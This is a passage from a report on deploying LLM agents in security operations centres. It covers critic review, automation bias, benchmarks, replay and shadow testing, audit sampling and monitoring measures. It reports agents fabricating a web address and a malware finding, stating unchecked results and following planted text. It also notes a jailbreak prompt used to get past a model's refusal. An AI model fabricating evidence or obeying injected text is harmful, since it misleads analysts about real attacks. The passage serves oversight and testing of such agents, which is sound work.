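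In one case, the review uncovered a problem that the Expert had missed. An alert flagged a suspicious sequence of commands, which turned out to belong to a legitimate monitoring job. The Expert reported that the job handled its credentials securely, but the Critic noticed that a credential was visible in the command line of an earlier process. The Director turned the investigation to that problem, and Slack's engineers reported it to the team that ran the service.

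### What the Critic can miss

The scores are a model's judgements, so the 25.8% is not a measured error rate. The Critic may reject sound findings and accept false ones. Slack acknowledges that its review could give a false sense of assurance, and tries to reduce that risk with a stronger model, narrow instructions and the timeline. It has not published a comparison of the scores with human judgements.

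A SOC could make this comparison by having analysts check 100 randomly chosen findings from each band. Even a low error rate in the top band would matter, because reviewers would be unlikely to look for errors there. If 5% of the "trustworthy" findings were wrong, about 3,200 of the 170,000 would be errors.

The Critic also depends on what the Experts retrieved. It can criticise a poor query, but it can't read the records a better query would have returned. A genuine result may contain false text that an intruder wrote.

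In an example that Slack published, a rule fired on the apparent loading of a kernel module, which is code that runs in the core of the operating system. A developer had in fact installed a software package, and the rule had matched part of a script's name. The Director recorded a preliminary assessment of "false positive" in its journal at 09:35 and noted at 09:40 that all four Experts agreed. Any Expert questioned in between would have had the Director's assessment in its prompt, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent opinions.

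The Critic gave a score of 0.87 to the finding that an authorised user was doing expected maintenance, but its own timeline listed three gaps: the investigation had not found the user's login, it had not found the command that started the installation, and a second check of the evidence was unreliable because it used the wrong field name and searched the wrong path. The conclusion was correct, but the missing login should probably have lowered the score, because an intruder using the developer's account could also have installed a package.

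Slack argues that an invented finding can survive the timeline step only if it fits the evidence better than the real observations it competes with. This may work well against random mistakes, but it is less reassuring for attacks, because the only trace of an intruder may be one record that contradicts an otherwise harmless story. Since the timeline step removes findings that the broader narrative does not support, human reviewers should also see the discarded findings, at least for important machines.

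### Whether checking uses up the time saved

Human review is worthwhile only if checking an agent's report takes less time than doing the investigation. In an early test on eight tickets, Banstola and colleagues at the University of South Florida included the work of guiding the agent in the times they recorded.

| Ticket | First pass | By hand | With the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By hand | 18:14 | 8:02 |
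| 3 | By hand | 17:35 | 7:46 |
| 5 | By hand | 14:57 | 6:56 |
| 7 | By hand | 12:48 | 5:01 |
| 2 | With the agent | 11:29 | 9:30 |
| 4 | With the agent | 9:15 | 8:51 |
| 6 | With the agent | 10:21 | 14:47 |
| 8 | With the agent | 10:29 | 6:48 |

The paper reports an average time saving of about 40%, although the total times give 36%. The saving was 56% when the manual pass came first and only 4% when it came second, because anyone repeating a ticket already knows the answer.

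The agent's effect can be separated from the effect of familiarity with the ticket if familiarity speeds up both methods equally. Let *g* be the time with the agent as a share of the time by hand, and *f* the time for a second pass as a share of a first pass by the same method. When the manual pass came first, the agent-assisted pass took 0.437 times as long, so *gf* = 0.437. When the agent-assisted pass came first, the manual pass took 1.041 times as long, so *f*/*g* = 1.041. Solving these gives *g* = 0.65 and *f* = 0.67, so the agent saved about 35% of the time and having seen the ticket before saved about 33%.

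With eight tickets, a single unusual case can change the result. On ticket 6, the decoding tools failed and the researcher decoded some network traffic by hand, then did it faster the second time. Without that ticket, the time saved when the agent came first would be 19% instead of 4%. The testers had also designed the agent, so other analysts might need longer to check its reports.

In the later deployment, one of the three main users did not clearly save time. This analyst took a median of 20.6 minutes per ticket, compared with an estimated 8 minutes by hand for routine tickets and 20 to 30 for complex ones. The comparison is rough because the recorded time included interruptions.

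Whether analysts use the agent depends partly on how quickly they can verify its evidence. In the first four weeks, they used it on only three tickets. It presented query results as text, which analysts didn't trust even when it was correct. One analyst repeated every query by hand. The researchers then had the tools capture a screenshot of each source's page, which the text-only model could not have invented. Over the next two months, analysts used the agent on 105 tickets and kept at least some of the screenshots in 90% of them.

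An agent's finding can be false even when the screenshot cited for it is genuine. In one ticket, the alert included a link to a known password-stealing program as background. The agent looked up the program and reported it as though it were on the machine, although no record connected the two. The analyst rejected the agent's verdict.

### What analysts accept from a model

Analysts rarely ask a model for a verdict when they can choose what to ask. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) examined 3,090 queries that analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4, and found that only about 4% asked for a judgement, such as whether something was malicious. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems, so it was poorly placed to judge. The study did not measure whether GPT-4's answers made the analysts faster or more accurate.

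An agent offers a verdict whether or not the analyst wants one. The figures that Banstola and colleagues report for the 108 live tickets make it possible to work out what analysts did with those verdicts:

| Agent's verdict | Analyst: harmless | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless (38) | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Uncertain (40) | 26 | 12 | 2 |
| Malicious (30) | 7 | 1 | 22 |

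Analysts overruled the agent fairly often when it suspected an attack, but they accepted all 38 of its verdicts that activity was harmless. Those verdicts may all have been right, but the table would look the same if the agent had missed an attack and the analysts hadn't noticed. No independent analyst rechecked the tickets.

The analysts did catch some errors. In one draft, the agent named a suspicious web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any query result. The address looked like a real finding, and the analyst discovered that the agent had made it up only by asking where it came from. Analysts rarely asked such questions, and they sent the agent a further message on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

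Written summaries need review as well. *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) tested summaries of 50 real incidents with 18 analysts. According to Banstola and colleagues' account of the study, summaries the model wrote alone often left out critical details or contained errors, while having the model and an analyst write them together could save effort and improve consistency.

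### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. It can lead people to follow wrong advice or overlook problems the machine did not flag. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of this bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

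The best measurement in security work comes from a Microsoft experiment reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional analysts each classified 25 emails as malicious or harmless. One group worked without AI. Another saw the agent's verdict and a short reason for each email, with suspected attacks at the front of the queue. A third got the same queue order but no verdicts.

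The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted errors and presented them as the agent's. Each queue included one attack labeled harmless and one harmless email labeled an attack, both with plausible reasons.

| Analyst's decision | Without AI | With the agent's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Missed an attack that the agent called harmless | 17% | 46% |
| Accepted a false "malicious" verdict, or made the same mistake unaided | 48% | 54% |
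| Correctly called an email harmless when the agent did too | 65% | 86% |
| Correctly called an email malicious when the agent did too | 82% | 88% |

Seeing a wrong "harmless" verdict made analysts far more likely to miss the attack. The differences for "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant. Each participant saw only one planted error of this kind, and queue order may explain part of the effect.

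It was sensible for the analysts to trust the agent's harmless verdicts unless the email itself looked suspicious. They were told that 95% of those verdicts were right, and they earned four points for recognising an attack and one for recognising a harmless email. At a 5% chance of attack, answering "malicious" would earn 0.2 points on average and answering "harmless" would earn 0.95. In a real SOC, where a missed attack can cost thousands of times as much as a review, the same behaviour would be much harder to justify.

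Bono concludes that analysts should not review emails that the agent has judged harmless, because they mostly agree with it anyway. Microsoft sells the agent and already runs it this way. Skipping these emails accounts for 83% of the productivity gain that Bono reports, a 6.5-fold increase in attacks found per minute of analysts' time. But the results also support letting analysts review these emails without seeing the verdict. The table applies the measured rates to 1,000 emails that the agent called harmless, 50 of which are attacks, as in the experiment.

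| Review | Attacks caught, of 50 | Harmless emails flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| With the agent's verdict | 27 | 133 |
| Without it | About 42 | About 333 |

Reviewers who don't see the agent's verdict catch about 15 more attacks but raise 200 more false alarms. The extra false alarms probably make this too much work for every email, but it is clearly the better method for a random sample meant to find the agent's mistakes.

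Doctors also defer to wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists made 560 AI-assisted assessments of whether tumour cells exceeded 25% of a sample. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement in 38 assessments (7%), and correct advice led them to fix a mistake in 29. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it understates how often they followed wrong advice when they received it.

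### Loss of skill

In interviews by Thurner and colleagues, one analyst said LLMs would probably affect SOC skills the way navigation systems affected map reading, and feared a generation of analysts who could not work without them. Other participants described a more gradual change, in which analysts skip one review because the model has been reliable, then another, until the model is making decisions that nobody has agreed to delegate.

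These are opinions, and none of the SOC studies here tested analysts' unaided skills before and after they began using an agent. There are some warning signs. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which people who got fluent help from an LLM felt they understood the material well but learned the least. At the university SOC, one analyst told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." Most analysts there are students still learning the job.

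A SOC can measure the effect by giving analysts a few resolved alerts each month to investigate without the agent and comparing their accuracy and speed over time. This also keeps them in practice for days when the agent is unavailable.

### Countermeasures

Asking people to decide before they see a machine's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. Singh and colleagues add that such methods can make people rely on the machine too little. In a SOC, the agent can gather and show the evidence first, then reveal its verdict after the analyst enters a provisional one, which preserves much of the time saved. The analyst still sees only the evidence that the agent chose, so the interface should also show the coverage table and any failed searches. Asking for a provisional verdict is most useful for sampled closures and important accounts, and least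 suitable when an attack is spreading quickly.

A SOC can plant errors to test whether reviewers are checking the agent's findings. Bono's method is to take resolved alerts, reverse the agent's verdict and supply a plausible reason. The SOC must keep these tickets away from the tools that carry out actions, and tell the analyst about the error immediately after the review. It needs a fair number of planted errors, because if analysts miss 10 of 20, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Bono's experiment shows that planted errors can measure automation bias, but it did not test whether they reduce it.

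Research outside security supports limiting reviewers' workload. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a review of aviation, medical and military research, which found that people are especially likely to skip independent checks under heavy mental load. In the pathology experiment, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but the resulting errors appeared to be larger. An analyst with six hours can do 36 reviews at ten minutes each, but a queue of 60 leaves only six minutes for each. The SOC should cap each analyst's reviews per shift and send the rest to someone else, or let the least urgent wait, because hurried approvals would look the same in the records as careful ones.

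Analysts should also record why they overrule the agent. At the university SOC, they deleted its recommended action from 34 reports and its stated uncertainty from 26. Of the 26 uncertain alerts that they closed as harmless, 15 came from one rule for Cloudflare tunnels, which make a private machine reachable from the internet. The analysts knew that students often set up these tunnels, but the agent had no source for that fact, which a recorded reason could provide. A senior analyst should approve any such addition to the agent's information because intruders also use tunnels.

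Reviewers should have to name the record they based their decision on even when they accept the agent's verdict. If only disagreement requires an explanation, agreeing becomes the quickest way to finish a ticket.

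## Testing the agent before deployment and monitoring it afterwards

Reviewers can correct individual reports, but before a SOC lets the agent close any alert without review, it needs to know how often the agent would close an alert about a real attack. Public benchmarks can help the SOC choose a model. The SOC then has to test the agent on the SOC's own alerts and logs, and keep testing for as long as the agent runs.

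### What the public benchmarks measure

The benchmarks differ mainly in how much of the investigation they leave to the agent. Meta's CyberSOCEval leaves the least, because the model gets a malware log or threat report and picks the correct answers from a list.

*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) presents the SIABench benchmark. The agent gets the files from an incident, such as a memory dump, and runs forensic tools to answer a series of questions. Early mistakes often spoil later answers. For example, an agent that fails to extract a malicious PDF can't answer questions about its contents. In a separate part, the agent uses a recording of the network traffic to decide whether an alert is real.

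*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) has the agent write its own queries on 57 log tables from a fictional company. Each question starts from an alert and asks for a fact several steps away, such as the account an attacker used. A correct answer earns one point. Otherwise, the agent earns 0.4 points for finding the last intermediate step, 0.16 for the one before it, and so on.

*DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) requires the agent to reconstruct a whole attack in sequence and cite the evidence for each step. GPT-5.5 found 84.5% of the relevant records on average but cited only 61.9%. GLM-5.2 found 67.1% and cited 59.8%. A SOC would therefore gain most from more complete citations if it used GPT-5.5, and from better searches if it used GLM-5.2.

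Elastic tests models on its own security product with 21 requests about one staged intrusion. The tools are live, so the agent opens real cases and chat channels. Elastic hides the models' names from the judge and caps the score at 6 out of 10 if the agent didn't make the tool calls its answer depended on.

The table gives the main results. Its CyberSOCEval figures come from *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a review of benchmarks by SentinelLABS, the research team of the security company SentinelOne.

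| Benchmark | Best published result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval (2025) | Up to the high 20s in percent on malware and about 53% on threat reports. Guessing would score 0.6% and 1.7%. | Searching for evidence |
| SIABench, incidents (March 2026) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 82% of questions on average, but answered every question in only 8 of 25 incidents. | Choosing the questions, and missing evidence |
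| SIABench, alerts (March 2026) | GPT-5 classified 98 of 100 alerts correctly in one set and 34 of 35 in another. | Searching the wider logs |
| ExCyTIn-Bench (2026 version) | Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 0.606 points. | Harmless alerts |
| DiagChain (August 2026) | The best setup got 39.6% of 849 attack steps right. | Harmless alerts |
| Elastic's model matrix (updated continuously) | The ranking depends on the task. | Harmless incidents and other companies' tools |

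Because ExCyTIn-Bench gives partial credit, at most 60.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers were fully correct. Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly; SentinelLABS quotes a best result of 0.368 from an earlier version. The first five rows also leave out GPT-6-Astra, the best model in APTInvestBench, so they probably understate what current models can do.

SentinelLABS argues that such benchmarks don't test the real work of a SOC. They supply the question and often the evidence, while analysts have to decide what to ask, what to ignore and when to get help. The benchmarks it reviewed don't measure how quickly a team detects or contains an attack. They also use language models to write questions or grade answers, sometimes models from the company whose products they test.

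Newer benchmarks address part of this criticism. In ALERT-BENCH, the agent chooses its searches and decides whether to close the alert. APTInvestBench removes logs, and Elastic checks what the agent did as well as what it wrote. *SecRespond* (2026) covers the response after a compromise. But none of them tests an agent that shares a queue with analysts for weeks, or measures whether the SOC stops intruders sooner.

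There is also no settled way to grade a complete investigation. *From Alert to Evidence*, a SANS paper on forensic triage, points out that investigations usually require more than a static summary (Blackard, 2026). According to the SANS Institute, the judges of its contest for forensic agents had to develop their own checks because no grading rubric existed.

### Why rare attacks change the picture

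Benchmarks also contain far more attacks than a real queue. Suppose a SOC receives 10,000 alerts a day, of which ten come from attacks. In the benchmark of Tsegai and colleagues, AIDA caught 218 of 225 attack alerts and escalated 12 of 1,022 harmless ones. At the same rates, the SOC could expect these daily results:

- Attack alerts caught: 10 × 218/225 = 9.7
- Harmless alerts escalated: 9,990 × 12/1,022 = 117
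- Precision: 9.7 / (9.7 + 117) = 7.6%

Precision falls from 95% to about 8%, although the agent is just as good at telling attacks from harmless activity. If π is the share of alerts that come from attacks, *r* the recall and *f* the share of harmless alerts that the agent escalates, then

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

AIDA's two tests show a smaller version of this effect. On the second simulated company, AIDA escalated a smaller share of harmless alerts than on the first, but its precision was lower because attacks were rarer.

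| Alerts | Share from attacks | Recall | Harmless alerts escalated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 18.0% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 94.8% |
| Second company | 5.9% | 95.0% | 0.6% | 90.5% |
| Example queue | 0.1% | 96.9% | 1.2% | 7.6% |

For half of the escalations in the example queue to be real attacks, the agent could escalate only about one harmless alert in 1,000.

Accuracy is even more misleading, because an agent that closed all 10,000 alerts would score 99.9%, while AIDA would score 98.8%. The share of closed alerts that are harmless is no better, because it would be at least 99.9% for both.

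A precision of 8% can still be worthwhile. Reviewing the 127 escalations at ten minutes each would take analysts about 21 hours a day, whereas investigating all 10,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. But analysts would still see about twelve harmless escalations for every real attack. The estimate of 117 false alarms a day is also rough because the benchmark produced only 12. Even if the SOC's alerts resemble the simulated ones, the 95% interval runs from about 67 to 204 a day.

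### Replaying past cases

The SOC should first run the agent on resolved cases, with the old tickets and any later notes hidden so that the agent cannot see the outcome. Threat-intelligence services can also reveal the outcome, though less obviously, because they may now flag an address that nobody recognised as malicious at the time. If the SOC saved the answers these services gave during the original investigation, the test should use those.

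Old verdicts can be wrong, particularly for alerts that one analyst closed in a few minutes, so two experienced analysts should recheck the most important cases. The SOC should also set some cases aside for the final test and never use them to adjust the prompt.

Each test case needs several runs, because results can vary even with the model's randomness setting at zero. Jajodia and colleagues found this when they ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on each task. They also found that GPT-5 sometimes stopped with a policy error when asked to analyse an attack, so they used a jailbreak prompt (text meant to get around a model's safety rules) to make it finish. A SOC should count such refusals as failed investigations, because its agent will have to work without a jailbreak.

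The number of attacks in the test limits what a perfect score can prove. If the agent misses a share *q* of attacks, the probability that it catches all *n* attacks in the test is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*qn*)

If the agent misses none of *n* test attacks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 3/*n*, because an agent with a higher miss rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching them all. Sixty attacks without a miss would put the bound at 5%. If the agent misses one, the bound is about 4.7/*n*, so the SOC would need about 95 attacks for a 5% bound. These must be separate attacks, not repeated alerts from one intrusion. Few SOCs have 60 well-documented attacks of their own, so most will have to add staged ones.

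The same rule applies to false alarms. GPT-5 raised none on SIABench's 80 harmless alerts, but its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.7%. In the example queue, a rate that high would mean about 370 false escalations a day.

### Removing log sources on purpose

The SOC should then repeat the cases with one log source missing at a time. SIABench assumes that all the evidence is intact, so even a high score there doesn't show how an agent handles gaps. The SOC should test at least four situations:

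- The source is missing, and the search tool returns an error.
- The source exists but has no records for part of the time window.
- The records arrive an hour late.
- A field has a new name, so the agent's usual query returns nothing.

When a source required by the closing rule is missing, the agent passes if it leaves the alert open and says in its report which source is missing. It may still close the alert if another source establishes a harmless explanation.

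The test system can also use the wrong data. Elastic's two main sets of tests need different alerts, and mixing the alerts corrupts the results without causing an error, so the test software prints the number of alerts and waits for approval before running the tests.

### Running the agent beside analysts

Next, the agent investigates live alerts while analysts handle the same alerts without seeing its verdicts. Its tools are read-only, so it can't change a ticket. Engineers often call this shadow mode.

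A senior analyst then reviews the cases where the agent and the analyst disagreed, without knowing which verdict was the agent's. The SOC should also check a sample of the cases where the two agreed, since both may have missed the same attack. The trial should last at least a month so that it includes weekends and month-end jobs.

Shadow mode is a good test of false alarms, speed and log problems, but it reveals little about missed attacks. The Illinois monitor raised alerts on only three successful attacks in about 20 months, so a one-month trial there might well have included none. The SOC should therefore stage harmless versions of attacks during the trial.

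### Letting the agent close one type of alert

If the agent passes these tests, the SOC can let it close one type of alert. A good choice is a common type with complete logs and a short list of required searches, where a mistake by the agent would do limited damage. Failed password guesses against ordinary servers may qualify, as long as alerts involving administrators still go to people. For the first two weeks, an analyst should check every closure within a day. After that, the SOC can check a sample.

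The criteria for giving the agent more authority, and for taking it away, should be in writing before this stage begins. Otherwise, the people who built the agent may find an excuse for each failure. The numbers below are examples.

| Measure | Allow another alert type after eight weeks if | Suspend closures if |
|---|---|---|
| Real attacks | The SOC knows of none that the agent closed. | The agent closes one. |
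| Planted attacks | The agent escalated all 60. | The agent closes one, until someone has found and fixed the cause. |
| Sampled closures | At least 95% contain every required search. | Fewer than 90% do in any week. |
| Required logs | No alert closed without them. | One alert closes without them. |
| Analysts' workload | Escalations stay within the cap on reviews. | The queue exceeds the cap for two days. |

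Each new alert type should go through the same stages, because success with password guessing says little about data theft.

A single switch in ordinary code should suspend closures. The agent can go back to shadow mode so that engineers can still study its behaviour. The SOC also has to find out when the fault began and reopen the alerts the agent has closed since, starting with those on the most important machines.

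Rolling back an agent requires enough analysts to take over its work. If the agent has been closing 800 alerts a day, handling them manually at 15 minutes each would take 200 hours of work a day. A SOC that has reduced its staff may keep a faulty agent running because it has too few analysts to replace it. Suspending the agent for one alert type at a time reduces the burden, and the SOC should practise doing this before an emergency.

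### Retesting after a change

Changing the model can invalidate earlier results even if everything else stays the same. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA on 300 alerts with several models, using the same prompts. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Attack alerts caught, of 54 | False alarms, of 246 harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 50 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 50 | 1 |
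| Gemma 4 31B | 54 | 31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 30 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 33 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 | 43 |

GPT-4.1 and Qwen had identical totals but disagreed on two alerts. A SOC should therefore compare individual cases after a change, because the total can stay the same even when the agent makes new mistakes.

A SOC sometimes has to change models because the provider withdraws the one it uses. Providers withdrew two of the 11 models in SIABench, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in September and October 2025. A SOC should use a fixed model version where the provider offers one, and start testing a replacement well before the old version is retired.

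Reasoning settings also affect performance in ways that depend on the task. Microsoft (2025) reports that lower settings reduced GPT-5's performance on ExCyTIn-Bench by nearly 19%. In *CTI-REALM* (2026), which tests how well agents write detection rules, medium reasoning effort did better than high effort in all three GPT-5 generations.

Parts of the agent that helped one model may not help the next. In SIABench, a step that summarised long tool outputs raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score in every category. With GPT-5, it raised the memory-forensics score from 65% to 76% but slightly lowered the malware score. More turns don't always help either. When Liu and colleagues let GLM-5.2 continue beyond 15 turns, it found more evidence but ordered the steps less reliably.

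After a change of model, reasoning setting or prompt, the SOC should repeat the full replay, including the cases with missing logs and planted text. A new model should also spend time in shadow mode. After a change to a tool or log source, engineers should update the coverage table, run the control queries and repeat every case that uses the tool or source. Unannounced changes are harder to catch, so the SOC should run a small set of fixed cases every night.

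### How many closed alerts to audit

Once the agent closes alerts on its own, analysts can check its work by reviewing a random sample of closures. As in the replay test, if *n* randomly chosen closures contain no missed attack, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed attacks among all closures is about 3/*n*.

| Closures reviewed, with no missed attack | Upper bound | Time at 15 minutes each |
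|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 75 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 750 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 7,500 hours |

At 40 a day, the 30,000 reviews in the last row would take more than two years, and the model would almost certainly change in that time. The table's figures also hold only if reviewers recognise every attack they see. In Microsoft's phishing experiment, analysts working without AI missed 17% of attacks. At that rate, the SOC would need about 36,000 reviews.

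Even with a bound of 1 in 10,000, the agent could be missing nearly 10% of the attack alerts in the example queue. AIDA would close about 9,870 alerts a day, so the bound would allow almost one missed attack alert a day, and the queue contains only ten.

A very good agent could also easily fail this audit. At its benchmark rates, AIDA would miss one attack alert for about every 32,000 alerts it closed. A sample of 30,000 closures would contain at least one missed attack about 61% of the time, which would push the bound above 1 in 10,000.

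Random audits are still useful for finding common faults. If 5% of closures lack a required search, a random sample of 100 will almost certainly include at least one. The SOC should therefore use random samples mainly to check the quality of investigations, and find missed attacks in other ways.

### Other ways to find missed attacks

The security team can measure the agent's false-negative rate directly by planting attacks. If it plants 60 and the agent escalates them all, the upper bound on the agent's miss rate for attacks of that kind is 5%. Establishing the same bound through random reviews would take tens of thousands of them. The team should carry out harmless versions of the attacks on real machines, so that the test includes the logs and detection rules. It should also vary the methods and times and warn a manager in advance. The result applies only to attacks like the planted ones,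 and a real intruder may do something the team never thought of.

Risk-weighted sampling focuses review on the closures most likely to be wrong. Suppose 500 of 10,000 closures involve administrators or rest on an empty result. Analysts review one in five of these and one in 100 of the other 9,500, or 195 in total. If ten closures are missed attacks and eight of them are in the risky group, the analysts will find 1.6 on average. If they reviewed 195 closures chosen at random from all 10,000, they would find 0.2.

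To estimate the total, the SOC divides each missed attack by its chance of selection:

estimated missed attacks = Σ 1 / (chance of selection)

Each missed attack that analysts find in the risky group therefore counts as five, and each one in the other group counts as 100. These weights make the estimate unstable when analysts find only one or two missed attacks. The SOC should never reduce a group's chance of selection to zero, because it would then learn nothing about mistakes in that group.

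The third method starts from confirmed incidents, including those that users or outside organisations reported. For each incident, an analyst lists every earlier alert that involved the same machines, accounts or addresses and checks which of them the agent closed. The analyst should then establish whether the evidence was missing from the logs, the agent failed to find it, or the agent found it and misjudged it, because each cause needs a different remedy.

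These are real attacks, so they are the most valuable cases for future tests. They are also a biased sample, because the SOC can trace only the attacks that somebody eventually noticed. Incidents can take months to surface, so the SOC should keep the agent's query logs and cited records for at least 18 months.

### Measures to watch

Missed attacks come to light slowly, so a SOC also needs measures that change as soon as something goes wrong.

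| Measure | What a change may mean |
|---|---|
| Share of alerts closed, escalated or marked uncertain | A change in the model, the prompt or the incoming alerts |
| Closures that rest on an empty result | A renamed field, a faulty query or a missing log |
| Failed citations per 1,000 claims | Invented identifiers or a new record format |
| Verdicts without the necessary tool calls | The agent is stating results it never checked. |
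| Overrides, separately for "harmless" and "attack" verdicts | Many suggest that the agent is wrong. Very few may mean that analysts have stopped checking. |
| Alerts affected by log gaps | A failed collector or a source that nobody connected |
| Refusals, errors and timeouts | A fault at the model provider or in a tool |
| Planted attacks missed | The agent has become worse at recognising attacks, or the logs no longer show them. |
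| Time from alert to verdict, and from verdict to containment | A growing queue, or slow approval of actions |
| Queries and cost per alert | The agent is repeating searches or following planted text. |

Elastic counts errors and timeouts separately from answer quality, which is good practice for a SOC too. An agent that answers correctly when it finishes, but doesn't finish on a third of alerts, needs a different fix from one that always finishes but is often wrong.

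The SOC should track each measure by alert type, because a serious fault in a rare type hardly affects the overall average. It can set limits for each measure using data from past weeks, as with log volumes. For example, if the agent normally closes about 40 alerts a day based on an empty query result, a day with 80 such closures justifies an immediate check. When a measure crosses its limit, a warning should go, day or night, to a named person with the authority to suspend closures.
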